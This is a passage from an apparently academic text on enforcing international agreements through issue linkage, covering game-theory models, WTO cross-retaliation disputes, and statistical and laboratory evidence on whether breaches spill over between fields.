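A state may also deal with many partners, who together can impose a larger loss on it than any one of them could alone. But adding partners has the same limit as adding issues. In *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation*, Bendor and Mookherjee (1990) proved that punishment by third parties brings no gain if all the relationships are identical and independent, because a state that every partner will shun after one breach may as well cheat them all at once.

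Partners can achieve more by punishing together when power is unequal. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, models three countries, each strong against one neighbour and weak against the other. The stronger country in each pair is the one that would lose less from a trade war, or even gain from it. The figures for the river and the fishing ground also fit this case if two neighbours replace the two issues. At δ = 0.8, the weaker neighbour can impose a loss of only 4 on a country that gains 10 by cheating it, so it cannot deter the cheating alone. If both neighbours punish any breach, a country that cheats them both gains 12 and loses 24, so it complies.

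The third country does not have to end all cooperation with the violator. The violator already loses 4 from the weaker neighbour's retaliation, so the third country needs to add a loss of only 6. Suspending cooperation worth 5 a year to the violator for two years would add 7.2. Because false alarms sometimes trigger punishment, countries have a reason to make it no harsher than necessary. Maggi proves that limited sanctions by third countries are enough in his model, and that they are needed only when a strong country cheats a weak one. He also finds that payments from weak to strong countries cannot fully replace such sanctions, because a promise to pay has to be self-enforcing too.

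Overlap in time matters because many treaties have an end date. If nothing will follow a treaty, neither side loses anything by cheating in its last year. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to comply in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People do not always behave this way in experiments. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) cite one experiment in which cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience, and another in which it lasted longer.

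Staggering end dates helps sustain cooperation when new agreements take time to negotiate. Suppose two states have two agreements like the trade agreement in the running example, each with a gain from breach of 6 and a stake of 4 a year. Each agreement lasts ten years, and negotiating its replacement takes another five. The states will not sign a replacement if either has cheated. If both agreements end on the same day, a state that breaks them in the last year gains 12 and loses nothing for five years. Its later losses are worth only 9.7 today, so it cheats. Because both states expect this, cooperation fails in earlier years too. If the states start the second agreement seven years after the first, one always has at least seven years left when the other ends. A state that breaks both then loses at least 18.5, so both agreements hold to the end.

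This works only if the states expect to keep making new agreements. If they knew which agreement would be their last, cooperation would unravel backward from that agreement's final year.

Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* that members of an organization who have finite careers can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if their careers and periods of overlap are long enough. David Pearce, in a 1992 survey quoted by yyasuda (2005), explains that members in Kandori's model carry out costly punishments because they reward themselves for their discipline after the defector has gone. The delay keeps the reward from benefiting the defector.

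States usually outlast their leaders' time in office. *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* models two countries whose leaders have finite, staggered terms. In the model, the leaders can sustain full cooperation only if they can stand for re-election. But if voters judge them mainly on recent performance, the leaders may collude to stay in office, and term limits may then help cooperation.

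Deposits are another way to deal with a known end date. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players decide after each round whether to pay a deposit, and what they get back at the end can depend on everything they did. A state that would gain 6 by cheating in the last year would comply if cheating meant forfeiting more than 6. For an arms limit, someone would have to hold the deposits and decide who had complied, and that decision again requires knowledge of hidden conduct.

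### How outsiders learn of a breach and why they would act

Outsiders can punish a breach only if they hear of it and believe it. This is easy if each state has a visible record. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome when each member has a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that is updated systematically.

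Without such labels, news of a breach can spread through further defections. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe a scheme, known as contagion, that Kandori and Glenn Ellison studied for players who do not know whom they are facing. A player who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone, and that player's victims do the same. Fear of a general collapse can deter the first breach, but it also gives a victim a reason to keep cooperating, since that slows the collapse. Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains Ellison's remedy, which is to moderate the punishment so that victims will carry it out while keeping it harsh enough to deter cheating.

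Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate contagion with large groups that know little about past conduct, and exclusion with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. States are few and easy to identify, so they can direct punishment at the violator, but they have difficulty observing the breach. A neighbour may notice that a state has broken an arms limit while other states see only an accusation and a denial.

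An institution can help enforce an agreement even if it has no power to punish. In Maggi's model, it investigates a breach that only the victim has seen and informs everyone else. He argues that if a government refuses to cooperate and the institution can publicize this, other countries can punish the refusal as they would the breach, so a guilty government gains nothing by obstructing. The argument fails if the government can secretly withhold documents. A state hiding a weapons programme would likewise appear to cooperate while showing investigators the wrong buildings.

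Even when outsiders believe the accusation, punishing the violator may cost them trade. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, argue that this is not a real problem if the rule also punishes those who fail to punish. Suppose an unharmed state would lose 4 a year by suspending trade with the violator for two years, starting now. If it discounts future losses by 20% a year, punishing costs it 7.2. If it refused, and three of its partners each suspended trade worth 4 a year to it for two years, starting next year, it would lose about 17. It therefore prefers to punish, provided it expects the others to do the same.

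Mahoney and Sanchirico also see a weakness in this reasoning. The rule works only if everyone keeps believing that others will follow it, even after someone has broken it. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the would-be punishers might ignore the rule too.

Coalitions that impose economic sanctions face a similar problem. Earlier statistical studies had found that sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded less often. Drezner (2000) argues that this happens because members of a loose coalition tend to drop out once the sanctions are in place, and that an international organization can help hold them together.

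### Why a victim may not report a breach

Third parties often depend on the victim for information. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that an honest victim may prefer to hide what happened, even if everyone would believe it. In the paper's example, three players, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times, and each chooses how much effort to make for the other. Both benefit if both make more effort, but the temptation to shirk also grows. The third player cannot see what happened, and the other two can hide past meetings but cannot invent them.

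If each pair meets once a year on average and the players discount the future at 10 percent a year, Ali and Miller's formulas give the following limits on how much effort the players can sustain.

| Arrangement | Highest effort |
|---|---|
| Only the victim punishes | 10 |
| Both others punish forever, and the cheat cannot hide the breach | 20 |
| Both others punish forever, but the cheat can hide the breach until the victim reports it | 13.2 |
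| As above, but the victim can also hide the breach | 10 |

The limit falls from 20 to 13.2 because Ann, after cheating Bob, may meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well. It falls further because Bob may not want to tell Carol. If he does, they will both shun Ann forever. Bob will then have only Carol left to lose, so she can trust him with an effort of no more than 10. Honest cooperation at that level is worth 110 to him. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and he can gain about 188 by cheating her. Permanent ostracism therefore achieves no more than punishment by the victim alone.

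Temporary ostracism can work better than permanent ostracism because, if Ann will eventually be forgiven, Bob still has a future relationship with her to protect and so has more reason to be honest with Carol. Ali and Miller prove that it does work better if the group is large enough or the players are patient enough, which at these numbers means any group of four or more. In their construction, guilty players are forgiven at different times. If everyone were forgiven at once, a player who cheated would not risk missing the others' return, and the scheme would lose its advantage.

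A state that detects an arms breach may stay silent if it needs the violator's cooperation to make its own promises believable. It may also have simpler reasons, since an accusation could expose an informer, and a government that publicly accuses a partner may have to act. Ali and Miller find that permanent ostracism does work if everyone knows when players met and the players can prove what happened, because silence then looks suspicious. States can easily arrange regular consultations, but proving what happened in a hidden laboratory is harder.

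### When both sides would rather forget the breach

If the partner in the running example detects an arms breach and ends both agreements, each state loses 6 a year, so both would gain by resuming cooperation. A violator that expects cooperation to resume after one year has little reason to comply, because it would gain 16 by breaking both agreements and lose only 4.8.

Economists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties could not all do better by agreeing to cancel it. A punishment can meet this test by making the violator compensate its partner, who then benefits from the punishment and has no reason to waive it. A payment of 20 the following year, required before cooperation resumes, is worth 16 at the time of the breach, which just offsets the gain from breaking both agreements. The violator would be willing to pay up to 30, because the restored agreements are worth that much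 to it. It could pay through trade concessions, opening its market while its partner keeps its tariffs.

When nobody can verify a breach, compensation gives the partner a reason to accuse an innocent state, because the partner collects 20 each time an accusation succeeds. Even an innocent state might pay, since it would lose both agreements if it refused.

Scott Barrett, an environmental economist, used renegotiation-proofness to study how much a treaty with many members can achieve. Suppose each of ten countries can cut emissions at a cost of 5, and each cut benefits every country, including the one that makes it, by 2. If all ten cut, each gets a net benefit of 15. A country that cheats saves 5 and loses 2, so it gains 3. To punish it, the other nine could stop cutting emissions for a year while the cheat makes its cut. But each of the nine would then get 2 instead of 15, so all ten would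 rather cancel the punishment. If every other member has to take part in the punishment, a treaty with these costs and benefits can sustain full cooperation among at most three countries.

Barrett concluded that treaties can usually attract many members or demand a lot from each, but not both. Harstad also finds that shallow agreements can attract more participants. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, note that patient countries may stay in a large treaty if they believe that leaving would cause membership to collapse, but say this threat may be implausible.

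Punishments become more credible if fewer countries carry them out. In the example with ten countries, suppose only two stop cutting emissions while the cheat makes amends. Each of the two gets 16 instead of 15, so they would refuse to cancel the punishment even if the others wanted to. The cheat gets 11 instead of 15, a loss worth 3.2 at the time of the breach, slightly more than its gain of 3. The other seven also get only 11, although they do not control the punishment.

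Maggi argues that third parties may be more useful when renegotiation is possible. If a victim can credibly threaten only a limited punishment, others have to provide more of the total punishment. He also expects renegotiation to be less of a problem when power is very unequal, because a punisher that loses much less than the violator has less reason to relent.

Karp and Sakamoto suggest a threat that requires no deliberate punishment. In their model, any country can abandon an agreement and reopen negotiations, but nobody knows what the next round will produce. A successful agreement lasts if its members think another success is possible but would take time. If they were sure of a quick replacement, each would be tempted to leave, hoping to free-ride on it. If they thought success was nearly impossible, they would settle for a mediocre agreement instead of holding out for a better one.

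Lost trust can also make punishment credible, because a state that expects its partner to cheat may want to leave out of self-interest. Suppose a state gains 4 from trade in a year when its partner complies and loses 16 in a year when its partner cheats. It is then better off leaving once it puts the chance of cheating above 20 percent. In the example where reputation had a one-in-five chance of spilling over, an arms breach reduced trust in a state with no trade record from 70 to about 60 percent. That would raise the expected chance of a trade breach by that state from about 19 to 23 percent, enough to make its partner leave. A promise to behave would not bring the partner back, because the partner no longer believes such promises.

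After five years of honest trade, the same arms breach would raise the expected chance of cheating only from about 5.9 to 6.4 percent, and the partner would keep trading. A threat to stop trading because of lost trust is therefore most credible when the trade was already barely worthwhile to the punisher. A state that wants to put a long-established trade agreement at risk needs something else, such as a rule both sides accepted in advance.

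### Cross-retaliation at the World Trade Organization

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a state that wins a dispute should normally retaliate in the same sector as the breach. If that is impractical or ineffective, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may ask to cross-retaliate by suspending obligations in other sectors or under other WTO agreements.

Cross-retaliation matters because small countries often hurt themselves when they raise tariffs. Their own consumers and factories pay more, while a large trading partner may be barely affected. If a small country instead stops protecting foreign copyrights or patents, it can get films, software or medicines more cheaply. This can make its threat more credible, because carrying it out hurts the punisher less.

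| Dispute | Retaliation the WTO allowed | Did the complainant carry it out? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the European Union over bananas | Up to $201.6 million a year from 2000, partly through services and intellectual property | No | Settlement in 2001; further disputes over tariffs until a wider agreement in 2009 |
| Antigua and Barbuda against the United States over online gambling | Up to $21 million a year through intellectual property, with final approval in 2013 | No | The United States kept its restrictions |
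| Brazil against the United States over cotton subsidies | A sum that varied from year to year; Brazil put it at about $829 million for 2010, partly through services and intellectual property | No | The United States paid about $147 million a year from 2010, then $300 million to settle in 2014 |

None of the three countries carried out its threat to retaliate across issues, but that alone does not show that the threats failed. Brazil had published a list of goods that would face higher tariffs and was preparing measures against intellectual property when the United States offered money. The payments allowed the United States to keep most of its cotton subsidies for several more years, much as a violator in the earlier example could buy its way back into cooperation. Ecuador obtained changes to the European import system, but the United States had also imposed retaliatory tariffs over bananas,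 so the changes cannot be attributed to Ecuador's threat alone.

Antigua's case shows the limits of authorizing retaliation. Antigua asked for about $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, and the arbitrators allowed less than 1 percent of that. The economic loss was too small to change American gambling law. A small country that depends heavily on a large one may also fear how the large one would respond, even to legal retaliation.

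In all three disputes, a tribunal established the breach before anyone discussed punishment. It could examine published laws, tariffs and subsidy programmes, but the process still took years, and the two sides argued at length about how much harm the breach had caused. A tribunal deciding whether a state had a secret weapons programme would lack most of this kind of published evidence.

Maggi lists eight disputes under the WTO and its predecessor in which a weaker country complained and a stronger one gave way. In 1980, for example, India complained about an American import duty, and the United States agreed to withdraw it before a panel had formed. Maggi suggests that the stronger countries feared losing their reputation with the wider trading community. He accepts that this interpretation is debatable and that WTO members had never openly imposed collective sanctions. Third countries may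 instead have been less helpful in later negotiations, which would be hard to detect.

Keck and Schropp (2007), in *Indisputably Essential*, observe that economists have explained trade cooperation mainly through the threat of reprisal, and have been less clear about why countries use an impartial court. One possible reason is that when a court decides whether a breach occurred and how much retaliation is fair, the victim finds it harder to exaggerate, and others can support its retaliation without having to judge the facts themselves. Under unilateral coercion, the accuser decides instead. VoxEU's *Coercive trade policy* gives the example of Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allowed the United States to sanction countries whose trade practices it found unfair.

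WTO rulings permit retaliation but do not require it, so the victim and the violator can still settle privately, as Brazil and the United States did. States that wanted a firmer threat could make suspension automatic unless both legislatures voted to stop it. This would make forgiveness harder but false alarms more damaging.

The rules also determine which issues states may link. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) compares three options: making cooperation in one area a condition for cooperation in another, forbidding sanctions across areas, and leaving states free to choose. The WTO system allows sanctions across its own agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. It has no ready-made way to suspend trade as punishment for breaching an arms limit, although members can claim a security exception when they restrict trade.

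### Trade penalties in climate agreements

Climate economists have proposed linking trade to climate policy, which no trade tribunal oversees. Karp and Sakamoto report that William Nordhaus (2015) concluded from a simple model of treaty membership that trade sanctions might be needed to solve climate change. He proposed a "climate club" whose members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his simulations, no stable club cut emissions much without such a penalty, but modest tariffs could attract many members who made substantial cuts.

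A uniform tariff gives members a reason to impose the penalty. A large importing region can gain from a small tariff because foreign exporters lower their prices to absorb part of it, whereas a trade embargo over arms offers no such gain. The gain disappears if outsiders respond with their own tariffs, so Nordhaus wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against the club.

The penalty mainly encourages countries to join. Membership is public, so the club knows whom to charge without inspectors. Ensuring that members keep their promises is harder. A member could announce a carbon price and quietly refund it to its own factories, and the club would have to detect this before applying the tariff. An arms agreement could also use trade penalties to attract signatories and still have no way to catch one that cheats.

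Governments also have to agree to the link. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined this choice in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022). A country that values its existing trade has a reason to hesitate, because a link puts that trade at risk if too few others cooperate on climate. The two states in the running example face the same choice at δ = 0.7, where tying a sound trade agreement to the arms limit would cause both to fail.

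### How domestic politics changes the threat

A government that threatens to end trade also has to deal with the people at home who would be hurt by it. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) examines linked cooperation between governments that also answer to an audience at home, so that cooperation in one relationship can depend on what happens in the other.

Voters can make a threat more credible. Suppose a leader would lose 4 units of support by ending trade but 5 by backing down after a public threat. The leader would then carry out the threat, even though the country as a whole would do better to forgive the breach. Exporters can have the opposite effect. If they would lose most of their foreign sales and have more influence than other voters, the leader might lose 6 units of support by ending trade, and would look for a reason to excuse the breach.

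Firms that compete with imports have the opposite interest, because suspending trade would protect them from foreign rivals. Their support makes punishment more likely, but it also gives the government a reason to treat weak evidence as proof of a breach. A partner that complies is therefore more likely to be punished too.

A punishing state can also use divisions within the other country. Brazil's plans to suspend patent and copyright protection threatened American companies that had nothing to do with cotton, which gave them a reason to press their government to settle. This pressure works best when the companies accept that their government broke its promise. If the evidence is secret or disputed, the accused government can present the punishment as an unprovoked attack and ask its exporters for support.

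## Statistical and experimental evidence of spillover

If a state's breach in one field leads to less cooperation with it in others, then states that break agreements should afterwards trade less, borrow on worse terms or sign fewer treaties than similar states that kept theirs. Similar states are hard to find because a government that defaults on its debts or leaves a treaty is usually in some kind of trouble, and the trouble might have changed its foreign dealings anyway.

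### Why compliance records mislead

Countries tend to sign the treaties they expect to keep. Suppose 100 countries find it easy to leave their currency markets open and impose restrictions in 10 percent of years, while another 100 find it hard and impose them in 60 percent. If 90 of the first group and 10 of the second sign a treaty against restrictions, and the treaty changes no country's behavior, the signatories will still impose restrictions in 15 percent of years and the other countries in 55 percent. This difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the treaty.

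Political scientists have argued over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Members that accept it commit not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), found that countries that had accepted the commitment restricted payments less than countries that had not. Governments also complied more when their neighbours did, which she read as a sign that they were competing for a good reputation with investors.

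Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF had encouraged countries to accept Article VIII only once they were ready to comply with it. When she modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand and still found an effect. However, matching only accounts for differences that researchers have measured, and they have not measured a government's private intention to keep its currency open.

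Selection also affects which breaches researchers can study, because states are more likely to breach when they have less to lose. If ten states could each gain 10 by breaking an agreement, and their losses in other fields would be 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, the five with the smallest losses would breach. A researcher who studied those five would find an average loss of 5. The average threatened loss across all ten states was 10, but the researcher would not observe the larger losses because they deterred the other five states. Studies of actual breaches can therefore understate spillover, though they can also overstate it when a crisis causes both the breach and the later loss of cooperation.

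### Reputation within one field

There is fairly good evidence that breaking an agreement harms a state's later dealings in the same field. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), Douglas Gibler found that leaders who had violated past alliances were less likely to form new ones than leaders who had honoured them. Mark Crescenzi and three co-authors reached a similar result in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), assuming that states judge a possible ally mainly by how it has treated states like them. The main weakness of both studies is that a state often abandons an ally when war has become too dangerous or it has grown too weak to help. Such a state would be a less attractive ally even if everyone forgave the breach.

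Many governments have signed treaties that let foreign investors take them to arbitration, often at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt, in *Contingent Credibility* (2011), found that these treaties increased investment only in countries that investors did not later take to the centre. Investment fell in countries that faced a case, and it fell further in those that lost.

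The extra loss after an adverse ruling suggests that investors learned something from it. But a government that seizes one company's mine may also be raising taxes and printing money, which would put investors off even without a ruling. And an investor who avoids a country that has expropriated another investor is using its record on investment to predict how it will treat investment. The country's partners in a fisheries treaty might not think worse of it for that record.

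### Debt and trade

Sovereign debt has a long record of visible breaches, so economists have used it to look for spillover into trade. Andrew Rose's *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2005) uses data on more than 150 countries from 1948 to 1997 to compare trade between debtor and creditor countries before and after the debtor renegotiated loans from the creditor's government. It controls for the size of each economy, distance and other usual influences on trade. After a renegotiation, trade between the two countries fell by about 8 percent a year, and the decline lasted around 15 years.

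Trade may fall after a default because creditors punish the defaulter, but a country that cannot pay its creditors often cannot pay for imports either. In *Is It Punishment?* (2011), Jose Vicente Martinez and Guido Sandleris compared defaulters' trade with creditors to their trade with other countries. Trade fell after default, but no more with creditors than with other countries. If creditors had been punishing defaulters, trade with creditors should have fallen most.

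In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz examined three centuries of lending and found little deliberate punishment. Argentina kept paying American bondholders in the 1930s, even though the United States bought little from Argentina and so had little trade to withhold. Tomz also found that creditor governments seldom used force just because a country had stopped paying. Famous interventions, such as the European blockade of Venezuela in 1902, had more to do with injuries to foreign citizens and their property. Other historians of debt, including Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier, give foreign coercion a larger role in the decades before 1914. But on Tomz's evidence, lenders mostly judged borrowers by their record as borrowers, as Downs and Jones's theory of separate reputations predicts.

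In *Noneconomic Engagement and International Exchange* (2009), Rose and Mark Spiegel argued that a debtor with many environmental ties to its creditor has more to lose from default, so lenders should trust it more. They found that pairs of countries with more environmental treaties in common also held more of each other's assets. The comparison covers a single point in time, so the main threat to a causal interpretation is any lasting quality, such as a capable civil service, that makes a country both keen to sign treaties and safe to invest in. Patience is one such quality in Rose and Spiegel's own model, where patient countries are more willing to join costly treaties and more likely to repay. A creditor might reasonably treat the treaties as a sign of patience without expecting anyone to cancel them after a default.

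### Cooperation after a state leaves a treaty

The broadest test of spillover between fields is *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), which studies open withdrawal from treaties. It covers every multilateral treaty in the United Nations register from 1945 to 2010. These 2,579 treaties had 74,255 ratifications and 572 unilateral withdrawals, in which a state left while the others remained bound. Because one exit often prompts more, Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

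Schmidt then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each other country joined per year. He compared the remaining members of the abandoned treaty with countries outside it, before and after the exit. To make the two groups comparable, he matched them on their trade and past treaty-making with the departing state, and on characteristics such as democracy and military capability.

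Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined on average 7.9 percent fewer such treaties than the outsiders. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and reached 9.8 percent after four. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, this means about 339 ratifications over the period instead of 368. Outsiders did not noticeably change their behaviour, although withdrawals are public and they could have learned of the exit as easily as the members could.

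This is hard to reconcile with a general reputation, because if an exit revealed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have become more careful too. Schmidt concludes that the reaction depends on having been directly affected by the exit. Members feel that the departing state has broken a promise to them, have to defend the treaty in public, and are harmed by the state's absence. As evidence, he points to stronger reactions when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, or when the state left an international organization, all of which attract more attention.

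When France withdrew from NATO's treaty on the status of forces in 1966, some fellow members reacted more harshly than outsiders did. American and West German officials wanted to punish France by driving a harder bargain, even though President Johnson had told his officials to avoid reprisals. Outside the alliance, Japanese officials said almost nothing in public, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris offered France a treaty. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until President de Gaulle died in 1970, and were back to their earlier rate by 1972. In Schmidt's full sample, a change of leader in the departing state made little difference, so this recovery may not mean that members had blamed de Gaulle rather than France.

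The main threat to his estimate is that something else may have damaged relations at the moment of exit. He tested whether members had already begun to withdraw cooperation in the two years before, and found no sign of it in the main sample. That makes a slow decline in relations an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a sudden quarrel that caused both the exit and the later drop in cooperation. He also could not measure how important each treaty was to each country. Members presumably cared more about the abandoned treaty than outsiders did, so they may have learned more from the exit about how the departing state would treat their own interests.

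Joining fewer treaties is also an indirect sign of distrust. A country that stays out of a multilateral convention to avoid one member gives up cooperation with all the others, so staying out would be a clumsy way to punish that member. However, the method should have made the result harder to find, because outsiders could no longer join the departing state in the treaty it had left. That should have lowered their count relative to that of the members, who had already joined.

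#### How far the damage spreads

Schmidt tested whether exits affected cooperation in other fields by putting economic and security treaties in one group and environmental and human-rights treaties in another. Exits from either group reduced later cooperation within that group. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on the environment and human rights. Exits from environmental and human-rights treaties had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and there were signs that this cooperation had begun to fall before the exit. The effects across groups became smaller when he removed treaties that belonged to both.

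These results are the best statistical evidence that damage can spread beyond the field where it began, but they do not directly test the link between arms limits and trade in the running example. Arms limits and trade agreements both fall into Schmidt's first group, so a loss of trade cooperation after a breach of an arms limit would count as damage within the group. Also, only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, far too few to estimate their effect on trade separately.

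In the running example, a state would keep the arms limit only if breaking it meant losing at least 2 in other fields. If its trade, worth 4 a year, fell by 7.9 percent for the next seven years, it would lose only about 1.0 at δ = 0.8. If trade fell by 8 percent for 15 years, as in Rose's study of debt, it would lose about 1.2. Ratifications are not trade, and the losses in Rose's study may not be punishment, but spillovers of this size would deter only states already close to complying.

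### Linkage and reaching agreement

The statistical evidence is more favourable to linkage as a way of getting agreements signed. Most earlier work had looked only at signed alliances, so it could not show whether linkage helped negotiations succeed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) included failed negotiations in a study of European alliance talks between 1860 and 1945. He matched negotiations in which a government had offered trade concessions with similar ones in which nobody had. The offers substantially increased the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points according to his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

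The main reason for doubt is that governments do not make such offers at random. A diplomat may bring up tariffs only when an alliance seems within reach, or may avoid the subject with a partner who is unlikely to sign anything. Matching removes this bias only if the data include whatever led the diplomat to expect success.

Security and trade ties also go together in more recent data. Eichengreen, Mehl and Chiţu (2019), in *Mars or Mercury Redux*, estimate that a defence pact raises the probability of a trade agreement between two countries by as much as 20 percentage points. They infer that the United States would find it harder to make trade agreements if it alienated its allies. But allies might have signed more trade agreements because they shared borders, enemies or political systems, in which case they would keep signing them after a quarrel over defence.

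Evidence that linkage helps states reach agreements does not show that it prevents breach. A trade concession can persuade a government to sign an alliance that it will abandon as soon as it receives the concession. If the offer brings in partners who would not otherwise have signed, linkage could even lower average compliance with alliances.

Poast tested compliance separately in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), using buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Their allies have strong reasons to desert them because defending them is dangerous. Poast found that allies committed fewer opportunistic violations against buffer states when the alliance included trade provisions than when it did not. Other countries also attacked these buffer states less often, and they more often avoided invasion and occupation. He argues that if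 linkage can help in such hard cases, it should help almost anywhere.

That inference depends on why some alliances had trade provisions. An ally that wanted a buffer state's grain or railways would be more likely both to write trade into the alliance and to defend the state whatever the treaty said. The study also concerns violations that pose no detection problem, because an ally cannot hide its failure to send an army.

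### Measuring the pooled condition in real markets

None of these studies measures the gain from breach or the stake. Economists have come closer with companies, because sales and prices are better recorded than what a government would gain from a breach. Much of this research finds that firms charge more when they compete in several of the same markets, as airlines do when they share many routes. But airlines choose their routes, so these studies face a selection problem like the one with treaties.

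Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, examined what linked punishment could have achieved rather than how firms had behaved. They studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two companies led both markets. They used 43 months of sales data to estimate how shoppers would respond to different prices, then calculated each company's profit if it kept prices high, if it undercut its rival for a month, and if a price war followed. From these profits, they worked out which prices the companies could sustain if undercutting was punished only in the market where it happened, and which they could sustain if it was punished in both.

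Linking made little difference. Eizenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the companies not each having an advantage in a different market, as the two states did with the river and the fishing ground. The estimates rely on an assumed discount factor and assume that the companies were competing normally during the period. They show only that pooling could add little in these two markets. Still, they suggest that two parties can meet in several places and have almost no spare enforcement power in one to use in another.

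### Two games with the same partner

Laboratory experiments solve the selection problem by assigning partners at random. In *Multigame contact and cooperation*, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) had 436 students in Lausanne play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time. Some played both games with the same partner, and others played each with a different partner. After the third round, a computer decided at random whether play would continue, and the probability of continuing took the place of the discount factor δ.

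The payoffs closely resemble those of the arms limit and the trade agreement. In the hard game, a player gained 81 points by cheating a cooperative partner and lost 75 in each later round if cooperation ended. In the easy game, the gain was only 9 and the loss was also 75. When the probability of continuing was 0.5, the expected future loss equaled one round's loss. Players with separate partners should then have cheated in the hard game, because they would gain 81 and lose 75. Players with the same partner in both games could link them, and would gain 90 by cheating in both but lose 150.

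Having the same partner in both games made no detectable difference to the average rate of cooperation in either game, at this or any other probability the researchers tried, although in theory it should have sustained cooperation in the hard game. It did change how cooperation was distributed. The first two columns of the table show how often both players cooperated when they chose their moves in the two games at the same time. The last two columns come from a later experiment in which they played the hard game first.

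| Both players cooperated in | Same partner | Different partners | Same partner, hard game first | Different partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| The hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| The easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Players who had the same partner in both games were more likely to cooperate in both or in neither. They were less likely to give up on the hard game while continuing to cooperate in the easy one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second).

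The players' reactions help explain this. Montez and colleagues looked at players who had cooperated in both games but whose partner then cheated in exactly one. When the probability of continuing was 0.5, 25 percent of those with a single partner responded by defecting in both games, compared with 15 percent of those with two partners. But 30 percent of those with a single partner forgave the breach completely, compared with 17 percent of those with two. A player thinking of cheating in the hard game therefore faced the full linked punishment only about a quarter of the time. Punishment this infrequent didn't deter much cheating, but it still destroyed a good deal of cooperation in the easy game.

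The second experiment, with 128 new students, strengthened linkage so that someone who cheated in the hard game could lose cooperation in the easy game within the same round. In theory, players with the same partner in both games could sustain cooperation in both even if the probability of continuing was as low as 0.06. Their cooperation in the hard game rose to 59 percent, from 42 percent when such pairs had played both games at once. It was also significantly higher than among players with different partners. But overall cooperation was 60 percent with the same partner and 57 percent with different ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

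The estimates are precise enough to exclude a large benefit. In the second experiment, players with the same partner in both games earned about 3 points more per round than players with different partners (95 percent confidence interval: about −8 to 15). Cooperating in both games instead of only the easy one would have been worth 75 points. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) reports the same main conclusion, that playing both games with one partner does not raise overall cooperation.

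#### Is the trouble linkage, or having two games to play?

Neither experiment included people who played only one game. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, added such a group in a study of 316 students in Britain. They used two prisoner's dilemmas, one with a high benefit from cooperation and one with a low benefit. They had predicted that playing both games with the same partner would increase cooperation, based on computer simulations in which players gradually adopted strategies that would have earned them more.

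The students instead cooperated less when they played both games with the same partner than when they played only one game. Their average rate of cooperation was about the same when they had a different partner in each game, so most of the decline seems to have come from handling two games at once. Governments may have less of this problem because they have separate ministries for separate treaties, but ministries that work separately are also less likely to link their punishments.

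Linkage can do harm when one of the linked games normally needs no outside enforcement. Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game in which a player does best to cooperate if the partner is expected to cooperate, and to play safe otherwise. Playing both with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the first game and coordination in the second, and it lowered payoffs. Many players punished only in the game where the breach occurred, so the threat was weak. Others occasionally punished in both games, which disrupted coordination in the stag hunt for no benefit. A state that suspends a useful technical agreement, such as one on air-traffic signals, over a weapons dispute would run the same risk.

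Older experiments, mostly designed around competing firms, gave mixed results. Montez and colleagues count five that lend some support to the theory, one that found no effect and one that found less cooperation. Most of these had a fixed or unstated end, so players may have had different ideas about how long their dealings would last. The one with a random end, by Yang and two co-authors, found less cooperation. But it compared people who played two games with people who played one, so it could not separate the effect of linkage from the burden of playing a second game.

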